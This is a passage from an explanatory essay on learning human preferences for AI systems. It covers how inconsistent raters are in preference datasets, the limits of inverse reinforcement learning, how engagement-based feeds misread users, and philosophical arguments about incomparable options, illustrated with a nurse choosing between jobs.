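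The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes. One rater, for instance, gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. In four cases (9%) the rater had apparently misread the task, for example by giving 47 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. The last case looked like a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

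Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of any reasonable preference that the content might engage, so it is not surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that category. The researchers worry most about judgements on contested values, where guesses probably do more damage than they do with greetings. Only four of the 44 cases involved such values, so this exercise provides little evidence about those judgements.

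Last, they examined what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. For each PluriHarms rater, they measured how much her scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of her scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results list 17 reversals with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two.

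Removing half the raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts. Another weakness of the measure is that prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 100 to everything about self-harm counts as more consistent than one who distinguishes requests for safety advice from requests for methods. A developer who removed the second rater would get stricter verdicts and might lose someone careful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters this way improves the reward model, and their results don't show that it improves the trained model.

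### Changed answers about kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this difficulty in *Moral Change or Noise?* by planning their repeats in advance. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the transplant. There were five sessions of 60 choices each, about two days apart on average. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

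Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients on randomly chosen sides. On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the facts were evenly balanced, when they took many facts into account, or when they thought for longer.

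Even the high end of that range is well below the rate that guessing would produce. Over six to ten repeats, someone who guessed every time would pick one patient more often by chance, and would depart from that "usual" answer about 34% to 38% of the time. Most participants evidently had some preference, though a single answer could misrepresent it. If a person departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

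People whose choices were less stable were harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate model on each participant's choices and tested it on choices left out of its training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. With a single model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, though that model did worse for every group. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would change if asked again the next day.

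Random answering doesn't explain everything. In the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session got worse as participants answered more questions. If these people had been equally erratic throughout, the models' error would have been high but constant, so at least some of them seem to have changed how they decided. The most stable participants changed too, relying increasingly on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone. The difference matters for deciding whether the earlier or later judgement should count. The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions over a period of days. Doctors, or the same people a year later, might behave differently.

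### Whether more data or better statistics would be enough

Many developers would reply that individual ratings don't need to be reliable, because errors average out over thousands of them. There is good evidence that averages are repeatable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertisements should appear in chatbots' replies, then repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones.

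But all three panels that produce a 75% majority would pass this test, because each half of a large enough panel will show about 75% for A. Ratings distorted by a bias that raters share would pass too. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out that a larger sample reduces random sampling error but does not reduce biases such as a tendency to pick the first option.

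In PluriHarms, averaging hid raters' differences on one pair of prompts but not on another. The two requests about reverse-engineering software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, because the individual differences cancelled out. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7 because the difference in wording shifted raters' scores in the same direction.

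The reply is stronger if it is limited to clear comparisons, where Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) partly supports this. Ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better", and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the "much better" comparisons to test their models. That seems sensible, but the raters changed about a quarter of even these judgements after three days.

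A more technical reply is that statistical methods can identify unreliable raters and give them less weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison between two responses, A and B, has a true answer, which may be a tie. The method infers the likely true answers from the votes, then uses them to estimate how often each rater reports A, B or a tie when each of these is the true answer. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training.

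The method brought some improvement. The researchers tried it with two language models, two datasets and three ways of training, and scored the results on two benchmarks. Of 36 comparisons with ordinary training, 15 showed a statistically significant gain and four showed a small drop. Ten of the 15 gains came from a single training method, SimPO, which had done very badly on one of the datasets without the weights. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For one dataset, the researchers didn't know who had given which rating, so they treated each rating's position in the list as if it identified the rater.

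A benchmark gain doesn't show that the method has found people's preferences, because the method measures a rater's reliability by agreement with other raters. If it rates everyone as equally reliable, the comparison with a 75% majority discussed earlier gets a consistency score of about 0.19, where 1 means full agreement and 0 an even split. The score is the same whether the raters lean weakly, disagree firmly or include many who guess. Over many comparisons, the method can identify people who guess, because their votes have little to do with anyone else's. But it will also give a lower reliability rating to someone who firmly and repeatedly disagrees with the majority. If most raters share a bias, it will rate them as reliable.

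Giving each rater one reliability score can also hide differences between topics, since a person may be consistent about violence but not about privacy. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied over four times as much between themes as between raters, and that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of it. Some themes may simply contain more varied prompts, however. Statisticians could add terms for topic, wording and position to their models, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. But a model can estimate the effect of wording only if somebody has varied the wording, so better statistics can't replace the checks.

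### What to do with each kind of answer

The same 75% should lead to different training data depending on how raters answer when asked again. If everyone leans weakly towards A, 75% is the right figure to train on. If the panel is firmly split, the minority's answers are as good as the majority's, and the developer should record two groups with different preferences rather than one group with a mild preference. If half the raters were guessing, 75% understates the preference, because everyone who had a view preferred A.

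Keeping only the raters who gave the same answer twice can make the data worse. In the panel that leans weakly towards A, 56.25% of raters choose A twice and 6.25% choose B twice. Among those who remain, A's share is 90% and the gap in reward scores doubles from 1.1 to 2.2, so the filter makes a weak preference look strong. In the panel where half the raters guess, the filter raises A's share only to 83%, because some guessers give the same answer twice by luck. It is better to keep all the answers and use the repeats to estimate how much guessing there was.

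The developer should drop items that give raters nothing to judge, such as a greeting. On other items, raters need a way to say that they have no preference. For constructed preferences, the developer should ask more specific questions. It could ask how balanced the neutral answer about Kanye West was and how directly it answered the question, instead of asking for one score. If scores still change with the wording, the developer should collect them under several wordings and avoid training heavily on the scores from any one wording. Specific questions also help when raters interpret "helpful" differently, since separate questions about information and emotional support leave less room for interpretation. If people give middling scores to replies that only repeat the prompt, the developer needs to fix the instructions or the rating screen.

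Basic testing is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. Adding reworded items raises the extra cost to 15–25% at most, while a full retest with interviews adds 50% or more. A developer who can't afford all of this should put most of the repeats on comparisons where several considerations conflict. Answers in the kidney study changed most often on these comparisons, and developers have the least reason to trust a rater's first answer to them.

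## Inferring preferences from what people do

Asking people what they want costs money, and their answers can change with the wording of the question. Behaviour is plentiful, and researchers can observe it without asking questions. AI researchers have extended the economists' idea of revealed preference from single choices to long sequences of actions, such as a drive across town or an evening spent on a phone.

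### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for a reward function that would make observed behaviour sensible. If a driver takes the coastal road every morning although the motorway is faster, the method might infer that she values the view or dislikes heavy traffic. A system that knew her reward function could go beyond copying her and plan a route for her in a town she has never visited.

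Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early and influential treatment of the problem in 2000. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) recounts that they described all the reward functions that fit a given behaviour and pointed out that many are degenerate, meaning that they fit the behaviour without explaining it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple example, a reward of zero for every action in every situation. Under that reward, all routes are equally good for the driver, so taking the coastal road fits it, but so would taking any other road.

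Less obvious alternatives fit too. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they take better actions more often but not always. With two options, this amounts to the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out a formula for all the rewards that fit a person of this kind. Leaving out the time subscripts, it is:

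r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s. The discount factor γ is how much a reward one step later is worth to her now, and E[ν(s′)] is the average of ν over the situations the action might lead to. ν can be almost anything, so an observer can pick a number for each situation and the formula gives another reward that fits her behaviour perfectly.

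Suppose the nurse is considering a training course, and a reward next year is worth 0.9 of the same reward now. If ν is 100 for having enrolled and 0 for everything else, the formula takes 90 off the reward for enrolling and adds 100 to the reward for whatever she does the year after. That later 100 is worth 90 now, so the two changes cancel and she behaves exactly as before. Her behaviour therefore can't show whether the course is miserable at first and rewarding later, or neither. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer has her discount factor (here 0.9) right, because all these rewards rank her possible plans in the same order.

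### Dropping the assumption that people are rational

So far the observer has assumed that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes her skill, habits, biases and false beliefs. Applying the planner to the reward gives her behaviour, p(R). The observer sees only this behaviour and has to recover both p and R. This is like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are. They could be 3 and 4, or −3 and −4.

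Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage by supposing that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every possible reward function fits. The proof takes one line: whatever the reward function, pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces the observed behaviour. Suppose the nurse has signed with the hospital. At least three pairs fit this and everything else she does:

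- **A rational planner.** It picks the action with the highest reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. She signed because she wanted to.
- **A perverse planner.** It picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. She signed because she wanted not to.
- **An indifferent planner.** It produces the same actions whatever the reward, and the reward is always 0. She signed, but she wants nothing.

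If people were rational, watching them in enough different environments would remove most of the ambiguity. It doesn't help here because all three pairs already predict everything the nurse would do in any environment. An AI system could therefore serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does for her, some reward function that fits her behavior would make its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

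### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a thing out. A very short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but printing the results of a million coin tosses usually takes a program about as long as the list of results.

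If a planner and reward fit the nurse's behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. Adding an instruction to run the pair therefore turns a program that describes it into a description of the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. But a program for the behaviour also needs only a few extra lines to become any of the three pairs above. For the rational planner, those lines would assign a reward of 1 to this behaviour and 0 to anything else, then choose the option with the highest reward. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

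A sensible account of what the nurse wants and what mistakes she makes probably needs a longer program. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the prices she would pay for wine and for chocolate. It would also have to settle which of her choices count as mistakes, but people disagree about this, and the same person can change her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the program must be longer. To prove it, they would need a formal definition of a sensible account, and anyone who had one would have more or less solved the original problem.

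Even without the conjecture, we can show that simplicity isn't enough to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. If we reverse every reward in the sensible account, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer.

One objection is that description length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and their result covers only languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number, take little code. That includes most languages anyone uses. To design a language that makes the sensible account short, somebody would already have to know what that account was.

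### Someone who opens a feed fifty times a day

No developer would build an assistant on the theory that its users want the opposite of everything they do. But the ambiguity also affects explanations that people take seriously. Suppose a user's phone buzzes fifty times a day, she opens a social feed each time, and she tells her assistant that she wants to stop. Here are three planner–reward pairs that predict this:

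| Planner: how she decides | Reward: what she wants | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs each opening correctly | The feed, which is worth more to her than whatever it interrupts | A faster feed with better posts |
| A buzz makes her open the feed before she has weighed anything | Time away from the feed | Silent notifications and a daily limit |
| She weighs each opening, but overestimates the chance that her family has written | Messages from her family, with no interest in the feed itself | A separate sound for family messages |

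Her statement that she wants to stop doesn't show which explanation is right, because saying something is also behaviour, and each explanation can account for it. If she enjoys the feed, she may say it because people admire self-control. If she acts on impulse, she may mean it. If she is listening out for her family, she may be tired of false alarms.

The assistant could experiment by giving family messages their own sound for a week. If she stopped responding to the other buzzes, most people would conclude that she had been waiting for her family. They would be assuming that she uses new information sensibly and that the new sound hasn't changed what she enjoys. Experiments like this are worth running, but they narrow down the explanations only if we already assume something about how she decides.

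### Assuming a model of human error

Researchers can choose such an assumption in advance by writing down how people tend to go wrong, then infer the reward with that in mind. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system designed to account for people underestimating how long things take will infer that she wanted to finish on time. A system designed on the assumption that people overvalue immediate rewards might instead infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. It could then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

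If an observer models a person's errors correctly, her irrational behaviour can even reveal more about her preferences than rational behaviour would. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe someone who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her movements don't reveal which she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

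The model of error will never be exactly right, however, and theorists disagree about how much that matters. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that even a small error in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. Suppose the nurse's training course costs 90 now and brings a gain of 100 next year. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.9 calculates that the two cancel out, but if it is really 0.91, the course is worth 1 to her. If the cost is 90 million and the gain 100 million, the course is worth a million to her, while the observer still calculates its value as zero.

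Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. The same holds for errors about how the world responds to a person's actions. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so some error is certain. However, if people really are noisily rational, the observer can misjudge how noisy they are and still rank their options correctly.

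Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too found that a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but their example requires a person whose biases affect exactly the actions in the data. They then added an assumption that rules out, roughly, someone who turns away from vanilla as chocolate improves and returns to vanilla as chocolate improves further. Under this assumption, the expected error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so halving the model error halves the limit on the expected reward error.

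They tested this with a video game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers built a model that imitated the players, blended it in varying proportions with a near-perfect player, and used each blend to infer where the players were trying to land. The closer the blend was to the real players, the more accurate the inference, and small errors in the model never caused disastrous errors in the inferred reward.

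These results are compatible. Hong and colleagues were looking for a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, and their theorem assumes that only one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. But their worst cases depend on allowing every possible reward function, and they accept that ruling some out in advance might help, provided the true one is not among them. It is easier for an assistant to find out which of three landing pads a pilot wants than what the nurse wants from her life, because the nurse's case has far more possibilities and little basis for excluding them.

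### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a model of error by training a neural network to learn the planner. They simulated people walking around a 14-by-14 grid, with seven squares carrying rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the risk of slipping, or gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones. Every type also had a noisy version. The researchers scored each method by using it to infer the rewards, planning the best route for those rewards, and measuring what share of the maximum true reward that route collected.

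Averaged over all the walkers, networks that learned the walkers' errors scored higher than networks trained on wrong assumptions about those errors. Networks trained to assume perfect planning scored 67%, and those trained to assume noisy rationality scored 80%. A network that learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards scored 89.5%. Another, which had no known rewards but started as a nearly rational planner and adjusted from there, scored about 86%.

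The method still needed a starting assumption. Without the nearly rational starting point, it scored 2.6%, so the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet this version predicted the walkers' actions better than any of the others. For perfect walkers on new grids, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% when the method started from near-rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this. A developer who chose between the two versions by their predictions would have picked the one that was much worse at inferring rewards.

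The neural network also had a drawback, because it could only approximate planning. With perfect walkers, the learned planners collected about 87% of the maximum, while an exact planner that assumed perfection collected 98%. The exact planner also did well with some biased walkers, scoring 96% or more with those who misjudged risks or gave in to temptation and 87.5% with the short-sighted ones. With noisy walkers, its scores ranged from 9% to 92%. In this task, a wrong assumption about noise could lower the score far more than a wrong assumption about bias. All the walkers were simulated, though, and Shah and colleagues point out that real people may make different mistakes in different tasks, which would make their errors harder to learn.

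### Assuming when people judge well

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People regularly infer each other's wishes and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what a reasonable person wants and when someone is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. Armstrong later proposed a scheme that relies on these assumptions to synthesise a person's preferences.

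For the feed user, such an assumption might be that people judge better when they are calm, informed and not in the middle of the activity. An assistant that adopted it would give more weight to what she says on a quiet Sunday than to what she taps on a busy Tuesday. The assumption seems reasonable, but it is a decision to trust one kind of behaviour over another, and in calm moments some people talk themselves into ambitions they don't really have.

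Newer technical work adds assumptions too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers a reward from the behaviour of several people, without requiring any of them to perform perfectly. Degenerate rewards still fit that behaviour, including one that gives the same amount to everything. The method narrows the choice by penalising rewards that make actions nobody took look best. It then selects a reward under which the people do much better than a baseline behaviour, which the developer must know or assume to be much worse. That could be an easy assumption to make about a robot arm, where the baseline can be random movement. It is harder to make about the feed user, because her assistant's developer would have to know whether opening the feed fifty times a day is good or bad behaviour.

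### When clicks and considered wishes disagree

Social media companies that rank posts by engagement infer what huge numbers of users want from what they do, and can misread them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these companies to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. Their mathematical model assumes that the platform tries only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading what they want.

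Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post, the impulsive side takes her straight to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. After each post, there is also a probability q that she could still benefit from more. On average, she benefits from 1/(1 − q) posts and then views another p/(1 − p) on impulse without benefiting.

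Suppose q is 0.9, so that she benefits from 10 posts. Each of those is worth 2 to her, and the time she spends on any post would be worth 1 elsewhere. If p is 0.5, she sees one post too many, so her session lasts 11 posts and leaves her 9 better off. If the platform finds more gripping posts and p rises to 0.9, the session lasts 19 posts but leaves her only 1 better off. The platform sees engagement rise by almost three quarters and concludes it has done well. At p = 0.95 she would see 29 posts and end up 9 worse off, so her considered side, which decides whether to open the app, would quit. The most engaged users can therefore be the closest to quitting.

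Higher engagement can be a good sign in this model, because people may stay longer and be happier for it when posts become more valuable to their considered side. But the platform can't tell from session length alone which side it is serving. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the considered side's preferences are the user's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and the model's recommendations would be reversed if the impulsive side's preferences counted instead.

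Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that the two can differ in practice. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then saw these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

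Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm picks the posts. By the standard of revealed preference, they like its choices. But when Milli and colleagues asked users, they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. A 2023 preprint of the study reports that the algorithm's posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users also felt worse about that side afterwards. The researchers then assembled a feed from the posts each user had said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but may also have contained more posts that users already agreed with.

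A user's survey answer may not be her real preference either, since she may enjoy political fights and not want to admit it. The study shows that engagement and survey answers measure different things, so a platform has to decide how much to trust each.

Different kinds of engagement can also suggest different preferences. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well. But people often reply to posts that annoy them,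 and the posts they replied to hardly matched their values. Among Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative.

Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest that users argue with posts they dislike, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this explanation causally, and replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions they recorded, so the finding about replies needs more data. Still, it suggests that a platform could learn more about what its users value by choosing better evidence, while still using behavioural data.

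### Whether there is a preference to find

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows only that behaviour alone can't identify a person's preferences. The person may still have definite preferences.

An example in their appendix shows the difference. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one possible pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. She calls, which means matching his bet so that both players show their cards. She may want his money and have worked out from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Her call doesn't reveal which she wants, but there is a fact about it, and somebody who could follow the reasoning in her head might find it out. They would have to know what her thoughts referred to, which is also a hard problem.

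The conclusion that Alice has no preference follows from the theorem only if we also assume, much as Samuelson did, that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour. On that view, people could never choose against what they want, so the feed user would be wrong when she said she wanted to stop.

Behaviour alone can't show that a preference is missing, either. As Amin and Singh explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), someone who wants nothing has no reason to act one way rather than another, so she may happen to act exactly like someone who wants a particular thing. Any method that was certain to recognise her indifference would therefore misread the other person as indifferent. The experiments in which people's answers changed with the wording are better evidence that some preferences don't exist until someone asks. But that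 evidence also depends on an assumption about how people decide, which is that a person with a settled preference would have recognised the same choice in different words.

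## Acting when a person is unsure or cannot rank the options

An assistant can question the nurse in several ways, watch what she does, and still not know which job she prefers. Both employers want an answer by Friday. What the assistant should do depends on why it doesn't know.

The nurse may have a preference that she hasn't discovered yet, or she may be unable to rank the jobs. Johan Gustafsson makes this distinction in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book about what rationality requires of preferences. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if you compared them, so a nurse who hasn't compared the jobs may already prefer one. She has a preferential gap only if she would find, on comparing them, that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

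### Why the jobs are not simply equal

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether someone who can't choose between two options finds them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. Similarly, if the hospital adds $500 to its salary, the nurse is pleased but no nearer to a decision. So she has no preference between the jobs even though she doesn't find them equally good.

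The test leaves other explanations open. She may have a preference she hasn't discovered. If she thinks the hospital could turn out much better or much worse for her than the clinic, $500 won't settle her choice. Nicolas Espinoza pointed out in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the comparison may instead be vague. Just as nobody can name the height at which a man becomes tall, there may be no exact salary at which the hospital becomes the better job.

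John Broome has argued that supposed gaps are really vagueness. If neither job is better at the current salaries, and the hospital raises its offer a dollar at a time until it is clearly better, there should be salaries in between at which it is unclear whether the hospital is better. At those salaries, it is still false that the clinic is better, because only the hospital's pay has risen. Broome's main premise is that if "the clinic is better" is false and "the hospital is better" is not false, then the hospital is better. That would make the hospital better at the salaries where this was supposed to be unclear. He concludes that there was never a range of salaries at which neither job was better, only a range in which it was unclear which one was. Critics have offered counterexamples to his premise.

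In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) argues instead that two things can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. Her example starts with Mozart, who was plainly more creative than a talentless sculptor. The sculptor then improves a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. One small improvement surely can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. If neither is better and they aren't equal, they stand in a fourth relation, which is parity. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) asks whether this argument is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never stops a pile from being a heap, so a single grain ends up counting as a heap.

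Chang denies that hard comparisons are just vague. When a man is on the borderline of baldness, we can settle the question by deciding to call him bald. But if the nurse tosses a coin and declares the hospital job better, Chang thinks it is still an open question how the jobs really compare.

This dispute matters to decision theorists. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the standard argument for transitivity depends on how it is resolved. An assistant can mostly ignore the dispute, because whether the jobs are on a par, incomparable or only vaguely ranked, asking the nurse another question would not uncover a settled ranking. The nurse can still choose sensibly. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that small amendment arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

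### Using several utility functions at once

A single utility function can't represent a preferential gap, because it gives each option one number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as giving each option a separate score for each value, or a range of scores, so that a system can recognise a hard choice.

Suppose the hospital job scores 10 for pay and 2 for free time, and the clinic job scores 4 for pay and 7 for free time. The nurse can only say that free time deserves between 0.4 and 0.7 of the weight, with pay getting the rest. Each weight in that range gives a different utility function. If free time gets a weight of 0.4, the hospital job's total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

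| Job | Total if time has weight 0.4 | Total if time has weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Clinic | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Hospital with one more point of pay | 7.4 | 4.7 |

The hospital job scores higher at weights below about 0.55, and the clinic job scores higher above that. One extra point of pay raises the hospital job's score at every weight, but the clinic job still wins at 0.7, which is consistent with the small-improvement argument. The hospital job would need nearly six extra points of pay to win across the whole range.

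The assistant can now use a simple rule and treat one job as preferred to another only if it scores higher overall at every weight in the range. This still rules out some jobs, such as one at a care home that scores 5 for pay and 3 for time, because the hospital job scores higher overall throughout the range.

Compromises are harder. A school job that scores 7 for pay and 4 for time gets 5.8 overall at a weight of 0.4, where it beats the clinic, and 4.9 at 0.7, where it beats the hospital. Neither job is therefore preferred to it under the rule, but at least one of them beats it at every weight in the range. If the nurse has a single true weight and just doesn't know what it is, the school job can't be her best option. If she has no single weight, the assistant has less reason to remove it from her list.

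An assistant could instead treat every weight in the range as equally likely and average the results. The hospital then scores 5.60 and the clinic 5.65, a gap so small that one extra point for the hospital's pay would reverse the result. Averaging is reasonable if the nurse has a true weight that she could discover. If she doesn't, the recommendation comes from an assumption she never made, that all the weights are equally likely.

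### Whether gaps lead to a sure loss

Gustafsson thinks incomplete preferences are irrational because they can lead a person to pay for something she could have kept for free. Suppose the nurse has the hospital job and a recruiter offers to swap it for the clinic job. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer the hospital. He then offers her the hospital job back at $500 a year less. She may accept this too, because the pay cut isn't enough to make her prefer the clinic, and she would then have her original job at a lower salary.

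She doesn't have to make both swaps. She might stay at the clinic, and then the recruiter would gain nothing. Gustafsson accepts this but argues that if she makes both, one of them must be a mistake. By the time she gives up the clinic, the original hospital offer is gone, and she is choosing between two jobs she can't rank. He concludes that her mistake is giving up the original offer. On his view, a careful person turns down a trade that might leave her with a worse version of what she has and can't lead to anything she prefers.

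The recruiter can exploit this caution too. He tells her in advance that he will make up to four offers in order, that she can accept only one, and that she keeps the hospital job at full pay if she refuses them all.

1. The hospital job at $500 less.
2. The hospital job at $1,000 less.
3. The clinic job at full pay.
4. The clinic job at $500 less.

She works backwards from offer 4, which she could either accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks leaving her with the clinic on lower pay and can't lead to anything she prefers to the clinic on full pay, so she would accept offer 3. Offer 2 then amounts to a choice between the hospital at $1,000 less and the clinic, and she could choose either. So refusing offer 1 risks leaving her with the hospital at $1,000 less and can't lead to anything she prefers to the hospital at $500 less. She accepts offer 1 and gives up $500 a year for a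 job she could have kept by refusing all four offers.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley replies with a rule that a person should not accept anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the hospital at full pay, the nurse would not accept it at $500 less. The rule also protects her against the four offers. Having refused the clinic at full pay, she wouldn't take it at $500 less, and having refused the hospital at $500 less, she wouldn't take it at $1,000 less. Refusing offer 1 can then lead only to the clinic or the hospital at full pay. Neither is worse than what offer 1 would give her, and the hospital at full pay is better, so she refuses offer 1.

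Gustafsson objects that past options are sunk costs, so a job that is no longer available shouldn't affect a choice between the jobs that are. This is a good objection when someone's preferences run in a circle, like the stamp collector's, because she could stick to a plan only by choosing against what she prefers at that moment. It is much weaker for the nurse, whose preferences don't settle which job to choose. She gives up nothing she prefers by staying at the clinic rather than taking the hospital job at lower pay, so she can take her past options into account when she decides.

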